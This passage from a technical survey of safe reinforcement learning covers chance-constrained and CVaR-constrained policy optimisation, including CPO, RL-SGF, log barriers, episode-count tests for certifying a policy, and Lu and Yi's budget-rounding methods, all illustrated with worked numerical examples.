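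Lu and colleagues also don't assume, as most earlier proofs do, that an episode may start in any state. That assumption would be especially awkward with a safety flag, because some episodes would have to start with the flag already at 0, as if the agent had failed before its first action.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, prove a weaker convergence result for requirements on the probability that a whole episode succeeds. Their agent must, with at least a given probability, reach a target while avoiding unsafe states, and do so at the lowest expected cost. Their algorithms converge with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy, but for a substitute objective.

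### Trust regions and projections

The safety gradient can also replace the cost gradient in algorithms that compute each step from the current safety level. Chen and colleagues point out that Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and its projection-based relative need only the gradients of the objective and the constraint. CPO approximates both by straight lines near the current policy and looks for the best step $\Delta$ within a trust region, a neighbourhood in which it relies on the approximation. For the joint chance constraint, the problem is

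$$\max_\Delta\;\nabla V\cdot\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[G]+\nabla\mathbb{E}[G]\cdot\Delta\ge1-\delta,\qquad\tfrac12\Delta^{\!\top}H\Delta\le\rho.$$

The matrix $H$ measures how much a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities, and $\rho$ sets the size of the trust region. If no step in the region can restore safety, CPO takes a step chosen only to improve safety.

Suppose a policy has two parameters and a safety probability of 0.96, where the required minimum is 0.95. The gradient of the return is $(4, 1)$, the gradient of the safety probability is $(-0.2, 0.2)$, and the trust region is a circle of radius 0.1. The step that raises the return most would lower the safety probability to 0.945. CPO chooses the step that raises the return most while keeping the predicted safety probability at 0.95. A projection method first takes the unconstrained step and then moves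 to the nearest point that satisfies the approximate constraint.

When the return and safety gradients conflict, the method in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) removes from each the part that opposes the other. In the example, this leaves $(2.5, 2.5)$ for the return and about $(-0.06, 0.24)$ for safety. The method then weights the two remaining parts so that neither dominates, and adds them. The table compares the rules. For this method, it uses parts of equal length and a total step of 0.1.

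| Rule | Step | Predicted gain in return | Predicted safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return only | (0.097, 0.024) | 0.412 | 0.945 |
| CPO | (0.091, 0.041) | 0.406 | 0.950 |
| Return step, then projection | (0.086, 0.036) | 0.378 | 0.950 |
| Hao and colleagues | (0.027, 0.096) | 0.203 | 0.974 |

CPO's step gains almost as much reward as the unconstrained step because it uses the entire safety margin. This puts the predicted safety probability exactly at the limit, so slight curvature or a small error in the gradient can violate the constraint. The margin may not even exist. If the limit is 0.95 and the safety probability is estimated at 0.96 from 400 episodes, the standard error is 0.01, as large as the margin.

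*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) notes that CPO's safety guarantee relies on exact gradients. Mestres and colleagues add that the exact update requires a lot of computation and that the practical version, which uses the approximations above, may violate the constraint during training.

Hao and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step, every update in which the gradients conflict both raises the return and lowers the risk. Their theorem also assumes exact gradients, and their model has deterministic dynamics. They measure risk by a discounted sum in which each violation counts for less if others came before it. If each state is either safe or unsafe and the policy is deterministic, this sum is the discounted first-exit cost. In an emergency-braking simulation, their method kept every tested state feasible, with a mean gap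 of 1.05% to the optimum. But because every update with conflicting gradients lowers the risk, the method cannot give up spare safety to increase the return, as CPO does.

### Safety during training

So far the aim has been a policy that is safe at the end of training. Papini and colleagues point out that this is enough for training in a simulator, but an agent that learns on a real machine has to be safe throughout training. Primal-dual methods generally don't ensure this. Mestres and colleagues warn that starting the multiplier below its optimal value inevitably leads to violations, as it does for the robot that takes the short route for its first 500,000 episodes.

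Under a chance constraint, training is safe if every policy the agent tries keeps the probability of failure in an episode at or below $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, 100,000 training episodes may still include about 5,000 failures.

**RL-SGF.** Mestres and colleagues propose an algorithm called RL-SGF (Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Gradient Flow), which solves a small optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and a quadratic constraint at every step. They state it for cumulative constraints. For the safety probability, write $m(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[G]-(1-\delta)$ for the margin by which the policy meets the limit. The problem is then

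$$\max_\Delta\;\nabla V\cdot\Delta-\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2h}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla m\cdot\Delta-\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2h}\ge-\alpha h\,m(\theta),$$

where $h$ is a step size and $\alpha$ controls how fast the policy may approach the limit.

The quadratic term in the constraint allows for curvature. If the gradient of $m$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and $h\le1/L$, then

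$$m(\theta+\Delta)\ge m(\theta)+\nabla m\cdot\Delta-\frac{L}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ge(1-\alpha h)\,m(\theta).$$

A safe policy therefore stays safe after the update if $\alpha h<1$. With $\alpha h = 0.1$, an update can use up at most a tenth of the margin, so the safety probability in the example can fall from 0.96 to no lower than 0.959.

The problem has an explicit solution, and the program needs no general-purpose solver. When the constraint matters, the step is

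$$\Delta = \frac{h}{1+u}\big(\nabla V+u\,\nabla m\big),$$

which is a primal-dual step with multiplier $u$. The difference is that RL-SGF calculates $u$ afresh from the current margin and gradients, so it has no multiplier to initialise or wait for. In the example above, with $h = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, $u$ is about 12.5. The step is $(0.011, 0.026)$, with a predicted gain in return of 0.07 and a predicted safety probability of 0.963. The allowance for curvature makes this step much shorter than CPO's.

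In practice the program has to estimate the margin and the gradients. Mestres and colleagues calculate how many episodes make the next policy safe with a chosen confidence. This number grows with the inverse square of the margin, so policies near the limit need many more episodes. For a very short step and $\alpha h = 0.1$, a standard bound for yes-or-no outcomes gives about 18,500 episodes to estimate a margin of 0.01 precisely enough with 95% confidence, and about 1.8 million for a margin of 0.001. Estimating the gradient imposes a further condition on the number of episodes. A guarantee for a whole run of 1,000 updates requires about three times as many episodes per update.

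With enough episodes, RL-SGF also comes close to a point where no small change to the policy can raise the return without breaking the constraint, though this point may not be the global optimum. The algorithm has to start from a safe or nearly safe policy, which the designer has to obtain another way.

**Log barriers.** Another way to keep every policy inside the limit is to add the logarithm of the margin to the objective:

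$$B(\theta) = V(\theta)+\eta\log m(\theta),\qquad\nabla B = \nabla V+\frac{\eta}{m(\theta)}\,\nabla m.$$

The logarithm falls without bound as the margin $m$ approaches zero, so gradient ascent on this objective with small enough steps never takes the policy past the limit. The gradient has the same form as the primal-dual gradient, with $\eta/m$ as the multiplier. With $\eta = 0.1$, the multiplier is 10 at a margin of 0.01 and 100 at a margin of 0.001.

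In the robot's room, the barrier with $\eta = 0.1$ has a single best policy, which takes the short route with probability 0.35 instead of 0.375. It keeps a margin of 0.002 and has a return of 7.4, 0.1 below the constrained optimum. A smaller $\eta$ reduces this loss but brings the policy closer to the limit, where the multiplier changes abruptly and the steps have to be shorter.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, for discounted cumulative constraints, a log-barrier method keeps every policy during training within the limits with high probability and ends with a nearly optimal policy. The number of samples grows like $\epsilon^{-6}$, compared with $\epsilon^{-4}$ for a comparable method that only keeps the average violation at zero. Safety during training therefore requires an extra factor of $\epsilon^{-2}$ in samples, which grows 100-fold when the target error is reduced to a tenth. The result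 requires conditions on the policy class, which also limits how closely the average and the last policy can approach the optimum.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2024) later extended the approach to whole episodes in *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint*, where the agent must stay in a safe set and reach a target set within a finite time. The best policy for this problem generally depends on the past, so they enlarge the state, much as the safety flag does, and search for a policy on the enlarged state. Under suitable assumptions, the parameters converge to the optimal ones, and the system meets the reach-avoid constraint with high probability. Of the guarantees for safety during training, this one is closest to the joint chance constraint.

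The barrier fails if the estimated margin is zero or negative, because the logarithm is then undefined. This happens easily with small batches. The robot's true margin is 0.002, and nearly four in ten batches of 400 episodes give a negative estimate. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* replaces the logarithm with a smoothed version that stays finite, so an agent can recover from unsafe states. However, the smoothed barrier is no longer infinitely steep at the limit, which was the mathematical reason a policy could not cross it.

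**Known safe actions.** If the designer knows which actions are safe in each state, the agent can draw only from those. Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, remove unsafe actions from the policy's distribution and rescale the rest, for example by drawing actions until one is safe. The policy gradient theorem still applies to the resulting policy, and the agent never leaves the safe set, even in its first episode. Suttle and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated quadcopter that had to avoid obstacles.

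This approach requires the designer to know the set of safe actions in advance, which most agents do not know. Every state must also have enough safe actions. On the slippery floor, any move near a chair may end in contact, so the robot could not take either route. Mestres and colleagues add that excluding actions can lower the best achievable return, and Suttle and colleagues do not quantify by how much.

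### A guarantee that the return never falls

The "safe policy gradient" of Papini and colleagues protects the expected return with high probability, but it does not guarantee that the agent stays within a safe set. If the reward captures all dangers and the first policy is acceptable, every later policy is also acceptable with high probability.

The guarantee follows from a bound on how fast the gradient of the return can change. Call this bound $L$, and let $g$ be the estimated gradient. If the batch is large enough that the error in $g$ is at most half its length, the true gradient has a component of at least $\lVert g\rVert/2$ in the direction of $g$. A step of size $\alpha$ along $g$ then changes the return by at least

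$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert g\rVert^2-\frac{\alpha^2L}{2}\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the gain predicted from the gradient, and the second is the largest loss that curvature can cause. With $\alpha = 1/(2L)$, the return rises by at least $\lVert g\rVert^2/(8L)$. Papini and colleagues derive this step size and the batch size by maximising the guaranteed improvement per episode. The batch size grows like $1/\lVert g\rVert^2$, so each update needs more episodes as the policy approaches an optimum.

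A policy's expected return can rise while its safety probability falls. If the robot gradually switches from the long route to the short one, its expected return rises steadily from 6 to 10, but its safety probability drops from 98% to 90%. Adding a failure penalty to the reward protects only the combined total, because gains in other rewards can still offset a loss in safety.

The method can protect safety directly if the designer uses the safety indicator $G$ as the only reward, but then the agent is not trained to do its task. In the original two-step example, with a baseline of 1, each update with this reward would need about 1,600 episodes for 95% confidence that the safety probability does not fall.

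### Testing a finished policy

None of these theorems guarantees that a particular trained network satisfies the constraint. A designer who needs assurance about the final policy can freeze it and count its failures in new episodes. This test requires no assumptions about how the policy was trained.

Suppose the true safety probability is below 95%. The probability of $n$ safe episodes in a row is then below $0.95^n$, which first drops under 5% at $n = 59$, where it is 4.9%. If a policy completes 59 independent episodes without failure, the designer can therefore claim a safety probability of at least 95% with 95% confidence. The confidence refers to the procedure, which passes an inadequate policy less than 5% of the time. For a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the number of episodes is

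$$n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln(1-\delta)}\approx\frac{3}{\delta}.$$

A limit of 1% requires 299 episodes, 0.1% requires 2,995 and 0.01% requires 29,956.

Good policies often fail the test too. A policy with a true safety probability of 98% has only a 30% chance of completing 59 episodes without failure. Allowing a few failures in a longer test improves its chance of passing without weakening the claim, provided that the designer fixes the number of episodes and allowed failures in advance.

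| Failures allowed | Episodes required for 95% safety at 95% confidence | Chance that a 98% safe policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 5 | 208 | 76% |

Successful constrained optimisation usually leaves a policy exactly at the safety limit, because extra safety reduces return. Such a policy passes a certification test at 95% confidence at most 5% of the time, however long the test. A designer who intends to certify 95% safety should therefore train for more, perhaps 98%. In the moon landing experiment, Chen and colleagues tested each policy on 200 episodes, where certification at 95% confidence allows at most four failures, or an observed safety of at least 98%. Their best method averaged 95.3%, which is consistent with the 95% target but not enough to certify it.

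Selecting a policy by its test result lowers the test's confidence level. If a designer runs the 59-episode test on 20 versions of a policy, each safe in exactly 95% of episodes, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. Requiring 117 episodes without failure from each version reduces this chance to below 5%. Repeating a failed test until the policy passes has the same effect as testing many versions.

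The test episodes must also resemble the conditions of use. Testing in a simulator measures safety only in that simulator, and safe behavior on a dry floor is little evidence that the policy will be safe on a wet one.

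## Limits on accumulated cost: chance constraints with a budget and CVaR

So far, a single unsafe step has made the whole episode a failure. That is too strict for tasks in which small amounts of harm are acceptable. For example, a power line can carry slightly too much current for a few minutes, but a long overload damages it. For such tasks, the designer can instead limit the total cost of an episode.

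### A budget for the episode

Let $c(s,a)\ge0$ be the cost of a step, and let $Z$ be the total cost of an episode. A chance constraint with a budget $d$ requires

$$\mathbb{P}(Z\le d)\ge1-\delta,\qquad Z=\sum_{t=0}^{T}c(S_t,A_t).$$

If the cost is 1 at each unsafe step and 0 at each safe step, $Z$ is the number of unsafe steps. With a budget of $d=0$, the condition $Z\le d$ holds exactly when every state is safe, so the constraint is the joint chance constraint from the earlier sections.

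A larger budget loosens the requirement. In the room with the chairs, 10% of episodes on the short route have three contact steps, and 2% of episodes on the long route have one. With a budget of two contact steps, only episodes on the short route can exceed the budget. If $\delta=0.05$, the robot may take the short route in half of its episodes, for an expected return of 8, compared with at most 7.5 under a budget of zero.

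### Why the remaining budget belongs in the state

Suppose the robot stands in front of a narrow gap between two chairs. If it has not touched a chair yet, it can slip once in the gap and stay within its budget of two contact steps. If it has already used both, one slip breaks the constraint. The robot is on the same square in both cases, so the square alone does not determine the probability of a violation.

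The designer therefore adds the remaining budget $b_t$ to the state. It starts at $d$ and falls with every cost:

$$b_{t+1}=b_t-c(S_t,A_t).$$

An episode violates the constraint if the budget is negative at the end. Assigning a cost of 1 to each such episode turns the constraint into an ordinary limit on expected cost, as with the safety flag, which is the special case of a zero budget.

With a discount, Chow and colleagues also divide the remaining budget by $\gamma$ at each step, because later costs count for less. At $\gamma=0.95$, a budget of 2 becomes $(2-1)/0.95\approx1.05$ after a cost of 1.

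A policy can ignore the remaining budget, but this usually lowers its return. Including the remaining budget in the state multiplies the number of states by the number of values the budget can take.

### The gradient of the violation probability

The derivation for the safety indicator $G$ also works for the indicator of an exceeded budget, because neither depends on $\theta$ once the episode is given:

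$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{P}(Z>d)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(Z>d)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t,b_t)\right].$$

This is essentially the formula Chow and colleagues gave in 2015. The estimate has the same problem with rare failures as the safety gradient, and the same baselines help.

The formula gives every episode over the budget the same weight, however far over it is. An agent that is certain to exceed the budget has no reason to limit the excess. If the size of the excess matters, the designer needs a different measure.

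### Average cost in the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes. The table compares three controllers for a power line, where the cost is the minutes of overload per day. Days not listed have no overload.

| Controller | Probability of more than 10 minutes | CVaR of the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes of overload on 5% of days | 5% | 12 |
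| 120 minutes on 5% of days | 5% | 120 |
| 11 minutes on 20% of days | 20% | 11 |

The 12-minute and 120-minute controllers have the same violation probability, but their CVaR differs by a factor of ten. Both satisfy a chance constraint with a budget of 10 minutes and $\delta=0.05$, while the 11-minute controller does not. Only the 120-minute controller exceeds a CVaR limit of 15 minutes.

A CVaR limit equal to the budget guarantees the chance constraint. If the worst 5% of days average at most 10 minutes, then at most 5% of days can exceed 10 minutes. This is a strict way to enforce the constraint, and all three controllers fail the CVaR limit.

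### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

To compute CVaR directly, the program would have to know which episodes belong to the worst fraction, and this changes with the policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is also the minimum of a simple expression:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(Z)=\min_\nu\left\{\nu+\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\nu)^+\big]\right\}.$$

Here $(x)^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. As $\nu$ rises, the first term increases at a rate of 1 and the second decreases at a rate of $\mathbb{P}(Z>\nu)/\varepsilon$. If the costs vary continuously, the two rates are equal when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes cost more than $\nu$. This $\nu$ is the value at risk (VaR). The second term is then the average excess over $\nu$ in the worst episodes, so the sum is their average cost.

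The formula also handles ties correctly. For the 12-minute controller, half of the worst 10% of days have 12 minutes of overload and half have none, so the average is 6 minutes. The formula gives the same value, since at $\nu=0$ it equals $0+0.6/0.1=6$.

Any other $\nu$ makes the expression larger. Apart from sampling error, a program that uses the wrong threshold therefore overestimates CVaR and enforces a stricter limit than necessary.

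### The gradient of CVaR

The optimal threshold $\nu^\star$ depends on the policy, but the gradient does not need its derivative. At the minimum, a small change in $\nu$ has no first-order effect on the expression, a fact known as the envelope theorem. The program can therefore hold $\nu^\star$ fixed and apply the score method to the rest:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(Z)=\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Z-\nu^\star)^+\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t,b_t)\right].$$

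Each episode's weight is now its excess over the threshold. If the threshold is 10 minutes, a 12-minute overload has weight 2 and a 120-minute overload has weight 110, before division by $\varepsilon$. Both have weight 1 in the gradient of the violation probability.

Chow and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for a limit $\ell$ on CVaR. In each iteration, it runs $N$ episodes with total costs $Z_1,\dots,Z_N$ and makes three updates:

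1. It moves the threshold $\nu$ in proportion to $\lambda\big(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_j\mathbb{1}(Z_j\ge\nu)-1\big)$. If $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 8% of the episodes reach the threshold, the bracket is 0.6 and the threshold rises.
2. It moves the policy along the gradient of the return minus $\lambda$ times the gradient of CVaR, with the current $\nu$ in place of $\nu^\star$.
3. It moves the multiplier in proportion to $\nu+\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_j(Z_j-\nu)^+-\ell$, the amount by which the estimated CVaR exceeds the limit.

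The step sizes shrink over time at different rates, so the threshold adapts fastest and the multiplier slowest. The policy updates can then treat the threshold as accurate and the multiplier as nearly constant. Chow and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy, as they do for their violation-probability algorithm, but they do not say how many episodes it takes.

For a fixed $\nu$ and $\lambda$, the problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process. The remaining budget starts at $\nu$, and the agent receives a penalty of $\lambda/\varepsilon$ for each unit by which the budget ends below zero. Such a process has a deterministic optimal policy. Chow and colleagues cite a proof that the constrained problem has one too, but the robot's fork is a counterexample if the choice of route is the robot's only decision. The CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes is 3 contact steps on the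 short route and 0.4 on the long one. With a limit of 1.8, a deterministic policy has to take the long route, for a return of 6. A policy that takes the short route in one episode out of four has a CVaR of exactly 1.8 and an expected return of 7.

The best policies for CVaR generally depend on past costs, but *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) lists several studies in which policies that use only the ordinary state worked well in practice.

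### Prashanth's version

*Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2014) treats the same kind of constraint for tasks that end when the agent reaches a terminal state. It proposes two algorithms. The first updates all its variables after each episode, including a separate running estimate of CVaR. The second averages over batches, which must grow during training because estimates from batches of a fixed size would stay biased. The paper outlines a proof of convergence to a locally optimal policy but reports no experiments. It also proposes a heuristic importance sampling scheme for finding high-cost episodes faster, but whether this scheme converges remains an open question.

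Prashanth writes the gradient as an average over the episodes that reach the threshold, which is correct for continuous costs but not when many episodes tie at the threshold. For the worst 10% of days under the 12-minute controller, the threshold is 0 and every day reaches it, so the average runs over all days and the gradient is a tenth of its correct size. Chow and colleagues avoid this by dividing by $\varepsilon$ instead of by the actual share of episodes that reach the threshold.

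A more serious problem is that the update rule in Prashanth's pseudocode replaces the episode's own cost with a running average $\bar Z$ over all episodes. Since this average barely depends on the current episode, the expected update is close to $(\bar Z-\nu)\,\nabla_\theta\mathbb{P}(Z\ge\nu)$. The average cost is usually below $\nu$, the threshold for the worst episodes, which makes the first factor negative. Implemented as written, the rule would then make high-cost episodes more likely, so the formula is a better basis for an implementation than the pseudocode.

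### CVaR gradients in practice

CVaR gradient estimates are noisy because only the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of a batch contributes. However, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* points out that the true gradient does not shrink with $\varepsilon$, since the factor $1/\varepsilon$ cancels the probability of landing in the tail. The gradient of a violation probability does shrink as that probability falls, so rare tails are easier to handle with CVaR.

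An agent that maximises the CVaR of its return also learns nothing from its best episodes, which Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success". An agent trained with a CVaR constraint is less affected, because the ordinary return still provides a gradient from every episode.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that updating the policy directly with the CVaR gradient was fragile for a four-legged robot. The method therefore updates the policy with PPO and learned estimates of how good each action is, but still updates the threshold and the multiplier with simple gradient steps. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) splits the updates in the same way, but it limits the CVaR of the cost of individual steps, which does not control how the costs add up within an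 episode.

### Why CVaR adds nothing to a yes-or-no failure

If an episode can only succeed or fail, there is no larger or smaller excess for CVaR to measure. Let the cost be 1 for a failed episode and 0 for a safe one, and let $p$ be the probability of failure. For $\nu$ between 0 and 1, the expression in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is

$$\nu+\frac{p\,(1-\nu)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is a straight line in $\nu$, so its minimum is at an end. If $p\le\varepsilon$, the minimum is at $\nu=0$, and otherwise it is at $\nu=1$:

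$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\min\left(\frac p\varepsilon,\,1\right).$$

Limiting CVaR to $\ell<1$ is therefore the same as requiring the failure probability to satisfy $p\le\ell\varepsilon$. For example, limiting the CVaR of the worst 5% of episodes to 0.2 means that at most 1% of episodes may fail. When $p<\varepsilon$, the gradient of CVaR is the gradient of the failure probability divided by $\varepsilon$.

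If $p>\varepsilon$, CVaR gives a worse training signal than the plain failure probability. The worst 5% of episodes are then all failures, and their average cost stays at 1 if the policy becomes slightly safer, so the gradient is zero. An agent that fails in 30% of its episodes would get no signal to improve, although the failure probability has a useful gradient. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* notes that researchers often overlook such vanishing gradients because they assume continuous rewards. In the algorithm of Chow and colleagues, a threshold that starts at 0 still provides a signal until it reaches 1.

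CVaR is useful for a safe set only if some violations are worse than others, for instance if the cost is the duration of contact or the force of a collision.

### Computing the violation probability with a rounded budget

Lu and Yi's 2026 method for the chance constraint with a budget applies to tasks without a final time, where each step costs at most 1. The total discounted cost must stay within the budget $d$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The method bounds the probability of violating this budget with what they call a Bellman distributional certificate.

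The remaining budget can then take infinitely many values, so Lu and Yi round it to whole units of size $u$. They also stop counting after $H$ steps, where $H$ is large enough that all later costs together are at most a small allowance $\alpha$. The initial budget and the charge for step $h$ are

$$b_0=\left\lfloor\frac{d-\alpha}{u}\right\rfloor,\qquad w_h(s,a)=\left\lceil\frac{\gamma^h c(s,a)}{u}\right\rceil.$$

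The budget is rounded down and the charges are rounded up, so rounding can only make the test stricter. If the charges stay within $b_0$, the true costs of the first $H$ steps are at most $u\,b_0\le d-\alpha$. Later costs add at most $\alpha$, which keeps the total at or below $d$. In one of the paper's examples, with $\gamma=0.95$ and $d=0.5$, the budget is 1,279 units and $H$ is 217. However, the rounded test can reject a policy whose costs often end just below the limit.

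The violation probability now follows from a recursion. Let $q_h(s,b)$ be the probability of exceeding the budget by step $H$, starting from state $s$ at step $h$ with $b$ units left. For a policy that takes action $a$ there,

$$q_h(s,b)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q_{h+1}\big(s',\,b-w_h(s,a)\big),\qquad q_H(s,b)=\mathbb{1}(b<0).$$

If the policy randomises, the right-hand side also averages over its actions. For example, suppose a robot touches a chair with probability 0.1 at each of three steps and is allowed one contact. If it touches a chair on the first step, it has no budget left, and the chance of another contact in the remaining two steps is 0.19. If it makes no contact on the first step, it exceeds the budget only by touching a chair on both remaining steps, which has probability 0.01. The overall violation probability is $0.1\times0.19+0.9\times0.01=0.028$.

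A learning agent does not know $P$, so the model-based algorithm of Lu and Yi estimates it from samples and builds a set of plausible distributions for each state and action. At every step of the recursion, the algorithm uses the distribution in this set that makes a violation most likely. With high probability, the result is an upper bound on the violation probability that holds for all policies at once. Trying many policies therefore does not weaken the bound, though it would weaken a test that counts failures.

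Even with the recursion, the best policy can be hard to find. Lu and Yi prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even when the dynamics are known and deterministic. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit.

### A policy gradient with a final check

Lu and Yi's second algorithm is a policy gradient method that does not estimate $P$. Its policy can depend on the state, the time step and the rounded budget. The program estimates the gradient of the violation probability as above, using only the first $H$ steps.

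During training, the algorithm aims for a violation probability of $\delta-2\rho$ instead of $\delta$, where $\rho$ is a safety margin. It minimises

$$-(1-\gamma)V(\theta)+\frac\beta2\big(q(\theta)-(\delta-2\rho)+z\big)^2,\qquad z\ge0.$$

Here $q(\theta)$ is the rounded violation probability, and $\beta$ is a fixed penalty weight. The penalty applies only to policies above the training limit, because below it the slack $z$ can make up the difference and reduce the penalty to zero.

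The gradient of the penalty is $\beta$ times the constraint error times $\nabla q$. The program estimates the error and $\nabla q$ from separate episodes, because noise shared between the two estimates would bias their product. Recursive variance reduction lets it reuse earlier gradient estimates.

After training, the program picks one of the policies at random and runs it for new episodes. It accepts the policy only if the observed violation rate plus $\rho/2$ is at most $\delta$. Otherwise, it returns "unresolved". With $m$ constraints and an error probability of $\zeta$, this check takes $2\ln(2m/\zeta)/\rho^2$ episodes per constraint. An accepted policy meets the original constraint with the chosen confidence.

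The guarantee for the training itself concerns approximate stationarity, not global optimality. Lu and Yi measure stationarity by the sum of three errors, which together are called the KKT residual:

- the length of the gradient of the Lagrangian
- the amount by which the policy exceeds the training limit
- the multiplier times the distance from that limit, which is zero if the limit is met exactly or the multiplier is zero

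The expected residual is provably at most $\epsilon$ after a number of steps that grows like $\epsilon^{-3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A policy with a small residual can still be far from optimal, and it may fail the final check.

Their theorem also makes the strong assumption that the constraint error shrinks in proportion to the gradient of the penalised objective. This generally fails when the constraint limits the return. Training then settles where the gradients of the return and the penalty cancel, which requires the policy to exceed the training limit because the penalty has no effect below it. The gradient of the penalised objective is zero at that point, but the constraint error is not. With a fixed $\beta$, the assumption therefore cannot hold for arbitrarily small $\epsilon$ in such problems. The final check does not need the assumption, so its safety guarantee is unaffected.

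### The policy gradient experiment

Lu and Yi tested the policy gradient method on a small artificial problem. The agent passes through eight states in a row and chooses a safe or a risky action in each. The safe action earns 0.45 and leads to a bad state with probability 0.002. The risky action earns between 0.72 and 0.87 but leads to the bad state with probability between 0.014 and 0.040. The bad state has a cost of 1 and ends the task. The discount factor is 0.95, the cost budget is 0.5, and at most 13% of episodes may exceed the budget.

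The agent can visit the bad state only once, and the discounted cost exceeds 0.5 only if the visit occurs within the first 13 steps. The constraint therefore limits reaching one state before a deadline, and the experiment does not test how the method handles accumulating costs. The policy had one parameter per state and did not depend on the time or the remaining budget.

Lu and Yi report one training run of 250,000 updates and 168 million episodes, with $\rho=0.0035$ and $\beta=80$. The table compares the policies by their true values.

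| Policy | Return | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of training | 4.167 | not reported |
| Last policy | 4.362 | 12.77% |
| Randomly selected policy | 4.295 | 12.60% |
| Best policy without randomness | 4.404 | at most 13% |
| Best randomised policy found by a numerical search | 4.510 | 13% |

The selected policy passed the final check. Its observed violation rate over 602,267 fresh episodes was 12.62%, and adding $\rho/2$ gives 12.79%, within the limit of 13%. The check needed that many episodes because the margin was so small, but they were less than 0.4% of the number used for training.

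The selected policy closed only about 37% of the gap in return between the starting policy and the best one found by the search. The last policy closed 57%, so selecting a policy at random lowered the return. Both policies exceeded the training limit of 12.3%, as expected with a fixed penalty weight, but the excess stayed within the extra margin.

The method produced a policy that passed an independent safety check, but the experiment was a single run on eight states. This is too little evidence to tell how reliably the method produces such policies, or whether it would work with a neural network.

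### Results for the model-based algorithm

The power network results in the section on approximate constraints come from running the model-based algorithm on the IEEE 14-bus test system. The algorithm chose among 145 fixed policies. With 1,000 or fewer samples per state and action, it never returned a policy. All 599 policies that it returned with more samples met the constraint.

Lu and Yi also ran the model-based algorithm on the eight-state problem, where it chose among all 256 deterministic policies. With 8 million samples per state and action, its average return was 4.400, close to the optimum of 4.404. With the same kind of expected-cost limit as in the power network, the return was only 3.908.

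This loss of 11% is much larger than the 0.2% in the power network. The expected-cost limit is based on Markov's inequality, which is accurate only if violations barely exceed the budget, and here they often exceed it by a wide margin. For example, a visit to the bad state at step 4 incurs a cost of $0.95^4\approx0.81$, about 1.6 times the budget. The limit therefore permits far fewer violations than the 13% that the designer would accept.

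## How optimal policies use the failures they are allowed

The joint chance constraint allows up to a share $\delta$ of the agent's episodes to fail. When acting safely reduces reward, an optimal policy uses this whole allowance and fails where failing saves the most effort or earns the most reward. More training does not remove these failures. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that even the optimal policy may have to violate the constraint intentionally.

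### After a failure

An episode counts as at most one failure, however many times the agent leaves the safe set. In the SPG-Actor-Critic formula, the safety flag $\xi_t$ multiplies the weight of every action, so an action's safety gradient is zero if the agent has already left the safe set. After that, only the return affects its behaviour. If the robot touches a chair on its second move, further contacts are not penalized, so the best policy takes the fastest route to the door, even if it hits more chairs.

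Schmid and colleagues computed such policies with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last time step and finds the best action in every state. In one test, a simulated vehicle moved at constant speed for 20 steps under random disturbances. The policy had to minimize the vehicle's squared distance from a central point while keeping it out of a restricted area with a probability of 90%. For comparison, they computed a second policy with a penalty for every unsafe step, and tuned the penalty to give the same 90% probability.

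When a disturbance pushed the vehicle into the restricted area, the second policy left the area as fast as possible, while the optimal policy drove on through it because staying longer carried no further penalty. This lowered the average cost from 7,580 to 7,260. Once the flag has dropped to 0, the optimal policy is the one that would be best without any constraint.

In a second test, a fishery had to catch as much as possible in 100 time steps while keeping at least 13 units of fish in the water throughout, with a probability of 75%. Below 13 units, the stock almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. The optimal policy fished hard early on and caught whatever was left when the stock was close to collapse. It landed 130.13 units on average, compared with 121.69 for the policy with a penalty per unsafe step.

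### Remembering a failure

An agent can behave differently after a failure only if it remembers that the failure happened. In the two-step example, with a reward of 1 for each risky action and a 10% limit on failures, an agent without this memory could earn at most 1.026, or 1.053 if it tossed a coin before each episode.

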